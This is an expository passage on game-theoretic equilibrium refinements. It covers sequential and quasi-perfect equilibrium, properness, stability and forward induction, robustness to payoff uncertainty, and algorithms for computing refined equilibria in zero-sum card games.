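Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium has two conditions. Sequential rationality requires players to do their best at every information set given their beliefs. Consistency requires those beliefs to be limits of beliefs derived from fully mixed strategies that converge to the equilibrium. At information sets that equilibrium play reaches, this means that beliefs match the strategies. The two trees for Mailath's table show how consistency works at other information sets. In one tree, player 1 chooses among Stop, Top and Bottom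 in a single move. Suppose the players expect (Stop, left), and player 2, if given the move, would believe that player 1 had chosen Top with probability *μ*. Left is then worth *μ* to player 2 and right is worth 1 − *μ*, so left is rational if *μ* is at least 1/2. Such a belief is consistent because Top and Bottom are both mistakes, and the fully mixed strategies can include them in any proportion. (Stop, left) is therefore a sequential equilibrium of this tree.

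In the other tree, where player 1 first decides whether to continue, Top requires a second accident. Consistency therefore requires *μ* to be 0, so player 2 must play right and (Stop, left) is not a sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that such pairs of trees are strategically identical, and on that view, treating them differently is a weakness of sequential equilibrium. Properness excludes (Stop, left) in both trees because it is defined on the payoff table.

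Kreps and Wilson gave an intuitive reason for the consistency condition. A player who reaches a point that the equilibrium rules out will look for some other way the others might have been playing, and will derive beliefs from that. They thought that every set of consistent beliefs could be explained this way. In 1987 Kreps and Garey Ramey showed that some cannot, and that in some games no equilibrium has consistent beliefs that can be explained this way.

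Van Damme thinks the intuition is at fault. A player who believed that the others had been following a different plan should also expect them to continue with it, but sequential rationality has the player respond to their original strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg refer to a better justification by Kohlberg and Philip Reny, in which players are so sure of how people play the game that watching others play it would not change their expectations.

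### Doubting others but not oneself

Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) also uses a sequence of fully mixed strategies that converges to the equilibrium. At every information set, the player's action must be optimal against the other players' strategies in the sequence, assuming the player will make no later mistakes of their own. The player's past mistakes matter only because they may have led to that information set.

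Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games and Proper*, relates the two concepts to two interpretations of the small probabilities. They may represent real mistakes, in which case players should expect to make some themselves, or slight doubt about what others will do, in which case players have no reason to doubt their own plans.

Mertens (1995) used a voting game to argue for the quasi-perfect version in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*. Two players agree on what the right decision is and vote in secret on who should make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks who decides, and the winner doesn't learn that there was a toss. Both players get 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it's wrong.

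In the payoff table, the dominant strategy is to vote for oneself and decide correctly, because a player who is certain to decide correctly gains nothing by leaving the decision to someone who might get it wrong.

Now suppose that player 1 would decide wrongly by mistake with probability *e*₁ and player 2 with probability *e*₂, and that player 2 votes for player 1 with probability *q*. Player 1's expected payoffs are

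- voting for player 1: *q*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *q*)(1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2)
- voting for player 2: *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*₂)

The first minus the second is (1 − *q*)(*e*₂ − *e*₁)/2 − *qe*₁, which is negative unless *e*₂ is greater than *e*₁. By the same reasoning, player 2 votes for player 2 only if *e*₁ is greater than *e*₂. These conditions cannot both hold, so in every perfect equilibrium of the tree at least one player votes for the other, which is a weakly dominated strategy.

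Both players would vote for themselves only if each thought the other more likely to make a mistake. Selten's definition doesn't allow this, because both players use the same two probabilities. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 sets *e*₁ to zero when comparing the two votes. The difference is then (1 − *q*)*e*₂/2, which is always positive, so player 1 votes for player 1. Player 2 votes for player 2 for the same reason. Mertens called the quasi-perfect concept "far superior".

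Blume and Meier are less sure. In one of their examples, a single player can take a payoff of 1 at once or move on and choose between 1 and 0. Moving on and then choosing 1 is quasi-perfect, but a player who might slip at the second choice should take the 1 at once. Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' mistakes. Under this compromise, the player takes the 1 at once, and both players in the voting game still vote for themselves.

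Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree that has that table. Suppose that, at some information set, action *c* is worse than action *d* given the others' mistakes. Then for every complete plan that includes *c*, there is a better plan that includes *d*, and properness makes the plan with *c* at most *ε* times as likely as the better one. As *ε* goes to zero, *c* therefore disappears from the player's behaviour at that information set. A theorist can thus rule out empty threats using only the payoff table.

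The converse is not quite true. Hillas constructed a table with an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every corresponding tree but not proper. An equilibrium must be proper, however, if a single sequence of mistakes supports it as quasi-perfect in all of these trees. Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels proved a slightly weaker version of this result in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?*.

### Mistakes as experiments

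Properness compares different mistakes by the same player, but not mistakes by different players. Fudenberg and He give an example in which this matters. A restaurant chooses between high-quality and low-quality ingredients, while a food critic and an ordinary diner each decide whether to eat there or stay at home. A good review raises the restaurant's payoff by 2.5, and a bad one lowers it by 2.5. The restaurant's payoffs are as follows:

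| Who comes | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Diner only | 1 | 2 |
| Critic only | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Staying at home is worth 0 to each customer. A good meal is worth more than 0.5 and a bad one less than −1. The critic gets an extra 1 for having something to review, and each customer loses 0.5 if the other customer is there too.

In one equilibrium the restaurant buys low-quality ingredients and both customers stay at home. Suppose the critic comes by mistake with a small probability *c* and the diner with a small probability *d*. High quality is then better for the restaurant by about 4*c* − *d*, so this equilibrium is perfect only because the definition allows the diner's mistakes to be more than four times as frequent as the critic's. It is also proper, since each player has only two strategies. Yet the critic has more reason to come. Even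 in a crowded restaurant, the critic gets 0.5 more from a meal than the diner would get from the same meal in an empty one.

Fudenberg and He turn this into a general condition. Take a strategy *s* of one player and a strategy *t* of another. The first player is more compatible with *s* than the second is with *t* if *s* is strictly optimal for the first whenever *t* is optimal for the second. This must hold for all beliefs that give every combination of strategies positive probability, as long as the two players agree about what everyone else will do. They may disagree about each other. A player-compatible equilibrium is a perfect equilibrium supported by mistakes in which the minimum probability of *s* is at least as large as that of *t* whenever this relation holds. Every finite game has one, because equal minimum probabilities for all strategies always satisfy the condition.

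In the restaurant game, the critic must therefore come by mistake at least as often as the diner. High quality is then the better choice for the restaurant, and both customers come.

The justification is that these "mistakes" are experiments. People play the same game many times against strangers and don't know how others behave, so they sometimes try a strategy to find out. Fudenberg and He model people in different roles who have the same expected lifetime and start with the same beliefs about others. They prove that, in a class of games including this one, the more compatible player tries the strategy more often over a lifetime. This holds whether people experiment optimally or use a simpler rule based on past frequencies.

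The model supports the comparison between players, but it does not show that the restaurant would learn to respond to the critic's rare visits as the equilibrium concept predicts.

*Extended Proper Equilibrium*, by Milgrom and Mollner, instead compares players by how much payoff they lose from their mistakes. But payoffs have no common unit across players, since multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten leaves that player's preferences unchanged. The definition therefore allows any such rescaling. If we multiply the critic's payoffs by a large enough number, the critic appears to lose more than the diner by mistakenly coming to the restaurant, and the equilibrium with bad food survives.

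Conversely, some player-compatible equilibria are not proper. In the three-by-three game, (M, C) is player-compatible because equal mistake probabilities support it.

### Which concept implies which

The labels "in the table" and "in the tree" refer to the two versions of perfection. Each entry in the last column of the table below names a game that shows why the implication fails.

| An equilibrium that is ... | is always ... | but need not be ... |
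|---|---|---|
| Proper | Perfect in the table; quasi-perfect in every corresponding tree | Perfect in the tree (voting game); player-compatible (restaurant game) |
| Player-compatible | Perfect in the table | Proper (three-by-three game) |
| Quasi-perfect | Sequential; perfect in the table | Perfect in the tree (voting game) |
| Perfect in the tree | Sequential | Quasi-perfect (voting game) |
| Sequential | Subgame perfect | Perfect (Game 1) |
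| Subgame perfect | Nash | Sequential (Selten's horse) |
| Perfect in the table | Nash, without weakly dominated strategies | Proper (three-by-three game) |

Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) extends the proof to quasi-perfect equilibria. If the game tree is fixed and the payoffs at its endpoints vary, the three concepts give the same equilibria except at a set of payoffs with a lower dimension than the whole, like a line in a plane.

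The proof starts from the fact that every sequential equilibrium is a limit of approximately quasi-perfect equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs. If these approximate equilibria change continuously with the payoffs, the limit is a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the original game. Because polynomial equations and inequalities describe all the sets involved, continuity can fail only at exceptional payoffs.

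The voting game is exceptional because every correct decision gives the same payoff of 1, whoever makes it. Almost any small change to the payoffs at its endpoints would make the three concepts agree. But such ties are common in models because they arise whenever players care only about the result, not how they reached it.

This equivalence does not include properness. In the tree where player 1 chooses among Stop, Top and Bottom in a single move, (Stop, left) is perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential, and remains so after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. It is not proper in any of these games, because Top is still worse than Bottom.

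## Stability against every small mistake

A perfect equilibrium needs only one sequence of ever rarer mistakes to support it, and properness narrows the choice of sequences. A truly perfect equilibrium must survive every kind of small mistake. If we impose any sufficiently small minimum probabilities on the players' actions, the resulting game must have an equilibrium close to the original one.

Strict equilibria such as (Up, Left) in Game 1 are truly perfect. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is also truly perfect, because it plays each action with probability at least one third and so remains an equilibrium whenever the minimum probabilities are below one third.

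Some games have no truly perfect equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg take this example from a 1986 paper by Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

T is Row's best choice whatever Column does. Column gets 2 from either action when Row plays T, so (T, L), (T, R) and every mixture between them are equilibria. Suppose Row plays M by mistake with probability *m* and B with probability *b*. Column's expected payoff is then higher from L than from R by *m* − *b*. Column must play L if M is the more common mistake and R if B is, so no single strategy for Column is best in both cases.

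### Sets of equilibria

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that the solution of a game should be a set of equilibria. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, explain the idea with a graph that has games on the horizontal axis and strategies on the vertical axis. A curve shows the equilibria of each game. Where the curve runs vertically, a single game has a whole segment of equilibria. A small change in payoffs in one direction may leave only equilibria near the top of the segment, and a change in the other direction only equilibria near the bottom. In that case, there are equilibria near the segment after either change, but no single point on it is close to an equilibrium after both.

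Other segments have nearby equilibria on only one side. Their endpoints can be perfect, because perfection requires nearby equilibria in just one direction, but the segments do not survive every small change. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that the graph of equilibria over all games is a continuously deformed copy of the space of games. It follows that every game has at least one connected set of equilibria that survives all small changes in payoffs.

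They wanted a solution to meet several requirements:

- Every game has a solution.
- The solution contains no weakly dominated strategies.
- It includes an equilibrium that satisfies backward induction.
- It does not depend on how one draws the game. In particular, adding a strategy that only mixes existing strategies changes nothing, since players could always have randomized for themselves. This requirement is called invariance.
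- Deleting a weakly dominated strategy, or one that is never a best response to the solution, leaves a game that has a solution inside the old one.

No rule that picks a single equilibrium can satisfy them all. In the table above, T strictly dominates both M and B. If we delete B, L weakly dominates R and the answer is (T, L). If we delete M instead, the answer is (T, R).

Backward induction and invariance also conflict if the solution must be a single equilibrium. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can take a payoff of 2, which leaves player 2 with 0, or play matching pennies for a prize of 1, which player 1 wins if the coins match. Player 1 takes the 2. Backward induction implies that player 2 would have played heads with probability one half.

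Suppose player 1 gets an extra option inside matching pennies, a device that pays out the original 2 with probability 1/4 and plays heads otherwise. Player 1 could already do the same by randomizing at the start. But the device is better than heads against either choice by player 2, so player 1 would now mix the device with tails. Player 2 must play heads with probability 2/7 to keep player 1 indifferent between those two. Varying the device produces every other probability, so a solution that satisfies both requirements has to contain all of player 2's strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg find this reasonable. Player 1 takes the 2 whatever player 2 would do, so player 1 doesn't need a precise expectation about player 2's choice.

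Sets also allow for doubts about an opponent's rationality. In another of van Damme's examples, two players take turns choosing whether to take the money on offer or leave it. If a player takes it, the game ends and the other player gets nothing. Player 1 is first offered 1 dollar, then player 2 is offered 2, and then player 1 is offered 4. If player 1 leaves the 4 dollars, each player gets 3. By backward induction, player 1 takes the first dollar, because each player would take the money at any later turn.

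If the solution contained only this equilibrium, deleting player 1's plan to leave the dollar and take the 4 later should not matter, because the plan is not a best response to that equilibrium. Without the plan, however, player 1 would always leave the 4, so player 2 would leave the 2 and both would end up with 3. The solution must therefore also include equilibria in which player 2 would leave the 2 with probability 1/4, which makes the plan worth 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as taking the dollar. Player 1 still takes the dollar in every equilibrium in the solution, but if player 1 did leave it, player 2 would no longer have to treat that as an isolated slip by an otherwise rational player.

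### What Mertens repaired

Kohlberg and Mertens tried three definitions, which differ in the changes a set of equilibria must survive. A hyperstable set survives all small changes in payoffs, and a fully stable set survives a large class of restrictions on the players' strategies. Both can include weakly dominated strategies. A stable set survives all small mistakes of Selten's kind and contains no smaller set that does. It excludes weakly dominated strategies but may violate backward induction.

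Faruk Gul found a game that shows the problem. Player 3 can stop and get 2, leaving nothing for players 1 and 2, or enter a game in which all three choose *a* or *b* at the same time. The payoffs after entry are as follows:

| | Players 1 and 2 each get | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | 3 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 differ | 1 | 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 match, player 3 differs | 0 | 1 |

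In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 3 enters and everyone chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability, which gives player 3 an average payoff of 2.75.

But player 3 would stop if players 1 and 2 both planned to choose *a* or both planned to choose *b*, because entering would then give player 3 at most 1. Suppose player 3 enters by mistake and then chooses *a* with probability *α*. Players 1 and 2 both choosing *a* is an equilibrium if *α* is above 1/3, and both choosing *b* is an equilibrium if *α* is below 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, so at least one of the two equilibria survives any given small mistake. Together they form a stable set that excludes the subgame perfect equilibrium.

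Mertens's definition, published from 1989 on, requires the solution to be connected. The equilibria of the perturbed games must also form a connected piece that covers every small pattern of mistakes, and no continuous deformation may uncover any of them. In Gul's game, the equilibria in which player 3 stops form two separate pieces, neither of which covers all values of *α*, so only the subgame perfect equilibrium qualifies. In the table with T, M and B, the 1986 definition gives a set of two points, (T, L) and (T, R), while Mertens's gives the whole segment between them.

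Van Damme reports that Mertens's sets meet all the requirements listed above. They consist of perfect equilibria of the payoff table and include a proper one. Adding players whose choices don't affect the others leaves the solution for the original players unchanged.

The definition uses algebraic topology, and Govindan and Wilson acknowledge that few non-specialists can follow it. They offer a simpler justification for stability, which strengthens backward induction by requiring every small pattern of mistakes to lead to a quasi-perfect equilibrium inside the chosen set. They prove that any rule that satisfies this condition and invariance picks only sets that survive all of Selten's mistakes.

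### Forward induction

Backward induction assumes that players will act rationally from now on, whatever has happened, and forward induction adds the assumption, where possible, that they have acted rationally up to now. The standard example adds an outside option to the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. Before they choose, player 1 can stay out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0.

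| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Enter, then Opera | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Enter, then Football | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 enters and both choose Opera. In another, player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose Football. The second equilibrium is subgame perfect, since both would choose Football if player 1 entered. It is also proper. If player 2 would choose Football, player 1 loses less by entering and choosing Football than by entering and choosing Opera, so properness requires the first mistake to be more likely.

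The forward induction argument against this equilibrium has five steps:

1. Entering and then choosing Football gives player 1 at most 1, while staying out gives 2. A rational player 1 will therefore never plan to do this.
2. Entering and then choosing Opera gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 2 also chooses Opera. It is a rational plan for a player 1 who expects that.
3. If player 2 sees an unexpected move and some rational plan would explain it, player 2 believes that player 1 is following such a plan.
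4. After entry, player 2 therefore expects player 1 to choose Opera, and chooses Opera too.
5. Player 1 can foresee this and enters.

On the rival reading, step 3 fails because player 1 intended to stay out and entered by accident. As with Selten's independent mistakes, the accident is no evidence of what player 1 will do next, so player 2 should expect player 1 to return to the equilibrium and choose Football.

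Player 2 does better by choosing Opera only if player 1 chooses Opera with probability above 3/4. Forward induction therefore works only if player 2 is fairly confident that entry was deliberate. A player who has seen many accidental entries might reasonably lack that confidence.

Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements lead to the same conclusion as forward induction without any assumption about how player 2 interprets entry. Suppose player 1 has a third option after entering, a device that gives the original outside option with probability 3/4 and chooses Opera otherwise. By invariance, adding this option should not change the solution. The device gives player 1 a payoff of 2.25 if player 2 chooses Opera and 1.5 if player 2 chooses Football, while Football gives 0 and 1. Player 1 will therefore never choose Football, so player 2 chooses Opera, and by backward induction player 1 enters. Defending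 staying out therefore requires giving up either invariance or backward induction.

Forward induction can also help a player who has no outside option. Suppose that, before an ordinary battle of the sexes, player 1 can publicly destroy 1 unit of their own payoff. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 3/4 without destroying anything, by choosing Opera a quarter of the time. Destroying the unit and then choosing Football gives at most 0, so if player 1 destroys it, player 2 should expect Opera, and player 1 can get 3 − 1 = 2. Keeping the unit and choosing Football gives at most 1, which is less than 2, so player 2 should expect Opera in that case too. Player 1 therefore gets 3 without destroying anything, just because the option exists. It is hard to believe that people reason this way, and van Damme notes that if both players have the option, stability requires some destruction to take place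 with positive probability.

In a repeated game the argument can favour player 2. Suppose the players play the battle of the sexes twice and expect to choose Opera both times, which gives player 2 a total of 2. If player 2 instead chooses Football in the first round, player 2 gets 0 and can recover the loss only if both choose Football in the second. Player 1 should therefore expect Football then and choose it too, which raises player 2's total to 3. Van Damme uses this argument to show that playing Opera twice is not a stable outcome.

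### Should a subgame have its own solution?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, which picks one equilibrium in every game, contradicts forward induction. It requires a subgame to have the same solution whether it stands alone or follows earlier moves. The battle of the sexes is symmetric between the players, so a theory that must choose one solution without favouring either player has to choose the mixed equilibrium. Each player then goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4 and gets an average payoff of 3/4, so player 1 does better by staying out. If player 1 enters anyway, player 2 must regard this as a mistake, because the solution of the subgame is already fixed and entry cannot signal anything.

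Under forward induction, by contrast, the solution of the battle of the sexes depends on what happened before that game. If player 1 had the outside option, both choose Opera. If player 2 had it instead, the same reasoning leads both to choose Football. A theory that accepts forward induction must therefore allow at least two solutions when the battle of the sexes is played on its own. Van Damme regards both approaches as coherent and leaves the choice to the reader. The case for forward induction seems stronger when player 1 has thought about the whole game in advance. If separate people make the decision to enter and the later choice, player 2 learns nothing about the second decision from the first, and staying out makes sense.

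Even its supporters disagree about how far forward induction goes. In 1989 van Damme proposed a stronger version. Suppose a player can take an outside option or enter a game with just one equilibrium that pays that player more. Entering should then signal that equilibrium. In the following game, player 1 gets more than 2 only in the equilibrium where player 1 enters and chooses U and player 2 chooses L:

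| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter, then U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Enter, then D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Some of Mertens's stable sets nevertheless have player 1 stay out. Hillas and Kohlberg defend them by supposing that player 1 expects player 2 to play L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Player 1 then gets 2 from either staying out or entering to play D, and only 1 from entering to play U. So if player 1 enters, player 2 has no compelling reason to expect U. If player 2 thinks D has probability 1/3, L and C are equally good for player 2, and the mixture is rational.

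### Small errors in beliefs

The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes survives every small mistake, for the same reason as the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt. But it is fragile to errors in a player's estimate of the other's play, because player 1 is indifferent only if player 2 chooses Opera with a probability of exactly 1/4. If player 1's estimate is any higher, Opera is the only best response, and if it is any lower, Football is. At the two pure equilibria, small errors in a player's estimate do not change the best response.

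In *Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games* (1984), Kalai and Samet proposed a concept that captures this difference. A collection of closed, convex sets of mixed strategies, one for each player, is absorbing if every player has a best response within their own set against any strategies sufficiently close to those in the collection. A persistent equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that lies in a minimal absorbing collection, meaning one that contains no smaller absorbing collection.

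A strict equilibrium is persistent because it is an absorbing collection by itself. The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes is not persistent. Strategies close to it can make either action a player's only best response, so an absorbing collection that contains it must include both actions for both players. That collection is the whole game, which is not minimal because it contains the two smaller absorbing collections formed by the pure equilibria. In the stag hunt, too, both pure equilibria are persistent and the mixed one is not. In Game 1, only (Up, Left) is persistent, because Up and Left are the only best responses to any fully mixed opponent. In the game with the outside option, only the forward induction equilibrium is persistent, in which player 1 enters and both choose Opera.

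Mixed equilibria can still be persistent where nothing better exists. In matching pennies the smallest absorbing collection is the whole game, so the mixed equilibrium qualifies. Kalai and Samet proved that every game has a persistent equilibrium that is also perfect and proper. Not every persistent equilibrium is perfect, however, as van Damme shows with this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
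| Top | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Centre | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

The whole game is the only minimal absorbing collection, so every equilibrium is persistent. In one equilibrium, Row plays Top and Centre with equal probability and Column plays Right. Row's mixture gives 1.5 against either Left or Middle, while Bottom gives 2, so Bottom weakly dominates it.

Persistence also depends on details that ought not to matter. Suppose that when player 1 enters and chooses Football while player 2 chooses Opera, the players play matching pennies for a stake of 4 instead of getting 0 at once. Each can still guarantee an average of 0. But if player 1 thinks they can predict player 2's coin, they now expect 4, more than any other outcome gives. This makes the whole game the only minimal absorbing collection, and staying out becomes persistent again. Van Damme suggests that the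 concept may be better suited to populations that learn or evolve than to players who work out the solution by reasoning.

### Doubts about the payoffs

All these refinements assume that the analyst and the players know the payoffs exactly. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, asked which equilibria the refinements can still rule out without this assumption. An analyst's model is at best approximately right, so there are weak grounds for rejecting an equilibrium that a refinement rules out in the model but not in slightly different models. They called an equilibrium near strict if it is a limit of strict equilibria of games that converge to the original. Since strict equilibria pass all the usual refinements, an analyst who takes the small differences seriously should hesitate to reject a near-strict equilibrium.

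The effect of small payoff changes depends on which games count as close. If any small change to a payoff table is allowed, adding a tiny bonus at the equilibrium outcome makes any pure equilibrium strict. Raising 2 to 2.01 did this for (Down, Right) in Game 1. If the game tree is fixed and only the payoffs at its endpoints can change slightly, empty threats remain empty. In the entry game, no tiny change makes the incumbent prefer fighting to accommodating.

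Now suppose instead that the entry game has a small chance, say one in a thousand, of very different payoffs: the entrant would gain 1 from a price war and lose by being accommodated, while the incumbent would get 2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. Only the entrant knows which version is true. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant enters only in the unusual version. The incumbent therefore moves only in that version, where fighting is better. This equilibrium is strict, even if the chance is one in a million. As the chance shrinks to zero, we get back (Stay out, Fight), the equilibrium that Selten set out to eliminate. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the players can be uncertain in this way, every pure Nash equilibrium is near strict.

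This example relies on the entrant knowing more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does, which is possible but unusual. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore also consider players who have private information only about their own payoffs, independent of the others' information. The empty threat in the entry game then fails again, since fighting is worse for the incumbent whoever enters. But they show that, under a slightly stronger definition, every pure equilibrium that is perfect in the payoff table is near strict, even if it is not subgame perfect.

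That restores (Stop, left) in Mailath's table, even in the tree where player 1 first decides whether to continue. If one player 1 in a thousand likes Top best, only that player continues, so player 2 should play left. It also restores the equilibrium that forward induction rejects. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that player 1 would get 3 instead of 1 from an evening of football together. Then only the football lover enters, and player 2 should respond with Football. If the players' private information can be correlated, the criterion resembles perfection with correlated mistakes.

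The critique shows that refinements rely on an unstated ranking of unlikely events. In the entry game, the analyst must assume that accidental entry is far more likely than payoffs that would make entry deliberate. In the game with the outside option, forward induction requires player 2 to think that an entrant with the stated payoffs is much more likely than a football lover. In each game, both probabilities are close to zero, and the payoff table does not show which is larger.

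Hillas and Kohlberg answer that a game should already include all the players' uncertainty. If there is a chance that the entrant enjoys price wars, the analyst should include that chance in the game and then apply the refinement. They think this approach is more general, because the analyst can add any probability of error explicitly. On this view, the 1988 results show which refinement fits each kind of doubt. If the players' doubts about all the payoffs, including their own, are as large as their doubts about each other's choices, any Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing. If they are sure of their own payoffs but not of the others', perfection in the payoff table is the right requirement. Backward induction is justified only if doubts about the game are much smaller than doubts about how people will play it.

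The reply is logically sound, but it requires the analyst to know how likely various strange payoffs are, even though the players themselves may hardly have considered them. Hillas and Kohlberg accept that without such strong assumptions, Nash equilibrium and perfection in the payoff table are good enough. Mertens, whose definition of stability goes furthest in the other direction, wrote in 1989 that he still had "some instinctive liking for the bruto Nash equilibrium".

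## Computing refined equilibria and what they gain

Doubts about the exact payoffs are a reason to prefer plain Nash equilibrium to its refinements, but they carry little weight in poker, where the rules fix the payoffs. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, known as the value of the game. Refinement can still help, because when the opponent makes a mistake, some equilibrium strategies profit from it and others gain nothing.

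### Equal values, unequal gains

In this version of matching pennies, Row hides a penny heads up or tails up. Column can either guess which side is up, winning the penny if the guess is right, or just grab the penny.

| Penny-grabbing game | Grab | Guess heads | Guess tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penny heads up | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Penny tails up | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Grabbing always wins the penny, so Column grabs in every equilibrium and Row loses 1 no matter how Row hides it. Every way of hiding the penny is therefore an equilibrium strategy. All these equilibria are perfect, because none of Row's strategies is weakly dominated.

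Suppose Column guesses instead of grabbing. If Row always hides the penny heads up, Row saves it when Column guesses tails and loses it when Column guesses heads. If Row hides it heads up or tails up with equal probability, Row saves half a penny on average against either guess, which is more than any other strategy guarantees.

Only this strategy is proper. If Row hid the penny heads up more than half the time, Column would lose less by guessing heads than by guessing tails, so properness would make guessing heads by far the more common mistake. Row would then do better by hiding the penny tails up. The same argument rules out hiding it tails up more than half the time.

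Computer scientists ran into this problem when they began to solve card games by computer. In *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) recall Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer's 1997 observation that a player following an equilibrium strategy that guarantees 1 dollar may keep playing for that dollar even after an opponent's blunder offers 10,000 dollars.

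Quasi-perfect equilibrium removes most such behaviour, but not all. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (2007) describes a game called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny and may then publicly give Alice another penny before she guesses heads or tails. Giving the extra penny is always a mistake. A standard program computed an equilibrium in which Alice guesses at random without a gift but always guesses heads after receiving one. That guarantees her only the gift, whereas a random guess would earn her a penny and a half on average. The bad equilibrium is quasi-perfect because Alice may believe that a Bob who gives gifts has probably hidden the penny heads up. Properness requires her to assume that Bob, apart from giving the gift, still plays sensibly and would exploit any bias in her guesses.

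Properness affects play even when both players see every move. Suppose player 1 chooses Up or Down and gets 0 either way unless player 2 then makes an error, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 after Up or 2 after Down. Down offers the larger gain, but a player 2 who expected it would take care to avoid the error there. In the proper equilibrium, player 1 goes Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3, which gains 2/3 on average against a player 2 who avoids only one of the errors, whichever it is. Miltersen and Sørensen used the same method to calculate that a proper player opens tic-tac-toe in the middle square with probability 1/13.

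### Perturb, solve, take the limit

A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and computers solve such programs quickly. Van Damme showed that a procedure by Melvin Dresher finds a proper equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff table. Miltersen and Sørensen made it efficient in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*. For Row in the penny-grabbing game, it works as follows:

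1. Find the highest payoff that Row can guarantee. It is −1, and every way of hiding the penny achieves it.
2. Find the strategies of Column against which some optimal strategy of Row gets more than −1. These are the two guesses, which count as Column's mistakes.
3. Among Row's optimal strategies, find the one that guarantees the most against those mistakes. It hides the penny either way with probability one half and guarantees −1/2.
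4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the mistakes that remain, until Row cannot gain any more from them. Here the procedure stops after one round.

Each round removes at least one of Column's strategies from the list, so the number of linear programs grows at most in proportion to the number of strategies.

Game trees need a different representation from the payoff table, because a player with 30 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion complete plans. Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel instead gave a weight to each sequence of a player's own moves, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those moves. For a zero-sum tree, this leads to a linear program of about the same size as the tree. The probability of a move is the weight of the sequence ending in that move divided by the weight of the sequence without it. If the player's own earlier moves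 rule out reaching the decision, both weights are 0 and the ratio is undefined.

Perturbation solves this problem. In Blume and Meier's one-player game, the player can take 1 at once or move on and choose between 1 and 0. Suppose each action must have probability at least *ε*. The player then moves on with probability *ε* and afterwards chooses the 0 with probability *ε*. Moving on has weight *ε*, and moving on and then choosing the 1 has weight *ε* − *ε*². As *ε* goes to zero, both weights go to zero, but their ratio, 1 − *ε*, goes to 1. In the limit, the player would therefore choose the 1 after moving on, even though the probability of moving on is zero. The algorithm has to take the limit of the ratio, since the limits of the two weights don't determine it.

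The form of the perturbation determines which refinement is computed. A minimum probability for each action gives a perfect equilibrium of the tree. Miltersen and Sørensen require every sequence of *k* moves to have a weight of at least *ε*ᵏ, which gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium. In the one-player game, choosing the 0 then has a weight of *ε*² however often the player moves on, so moving on adds no further loss. Their algorithm treats *ε* as a symbol and finds formulas that hold for all sufficiently small values.

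Setting *ε* to a tiny number is impractical because values that are certain to be small enough cause fatal rounding errors, and exact arithmetic is too slow. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) presents an algorithm that avoids this problem. It starts with a moderate *ε*, solves the linear program and checks whether the same set of variables would determine the solution for every smaller *ε*. If not, it halves *ε* and tries again. In a few minutes, it solved card games with tens of thousands of decision points and outcomes, up to ten thousand times larger than earlier exact methods could handle.

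### Approximation in large games

Linear programming becomes impractical for trees with more than roughly 100 million nodes. Solvers for larger games improve both players' strategies step by step and stop when the remaining error is small. But a decision that arises once in a million games hardly affects the average payoff, so play there can still be poor when the solver stops.

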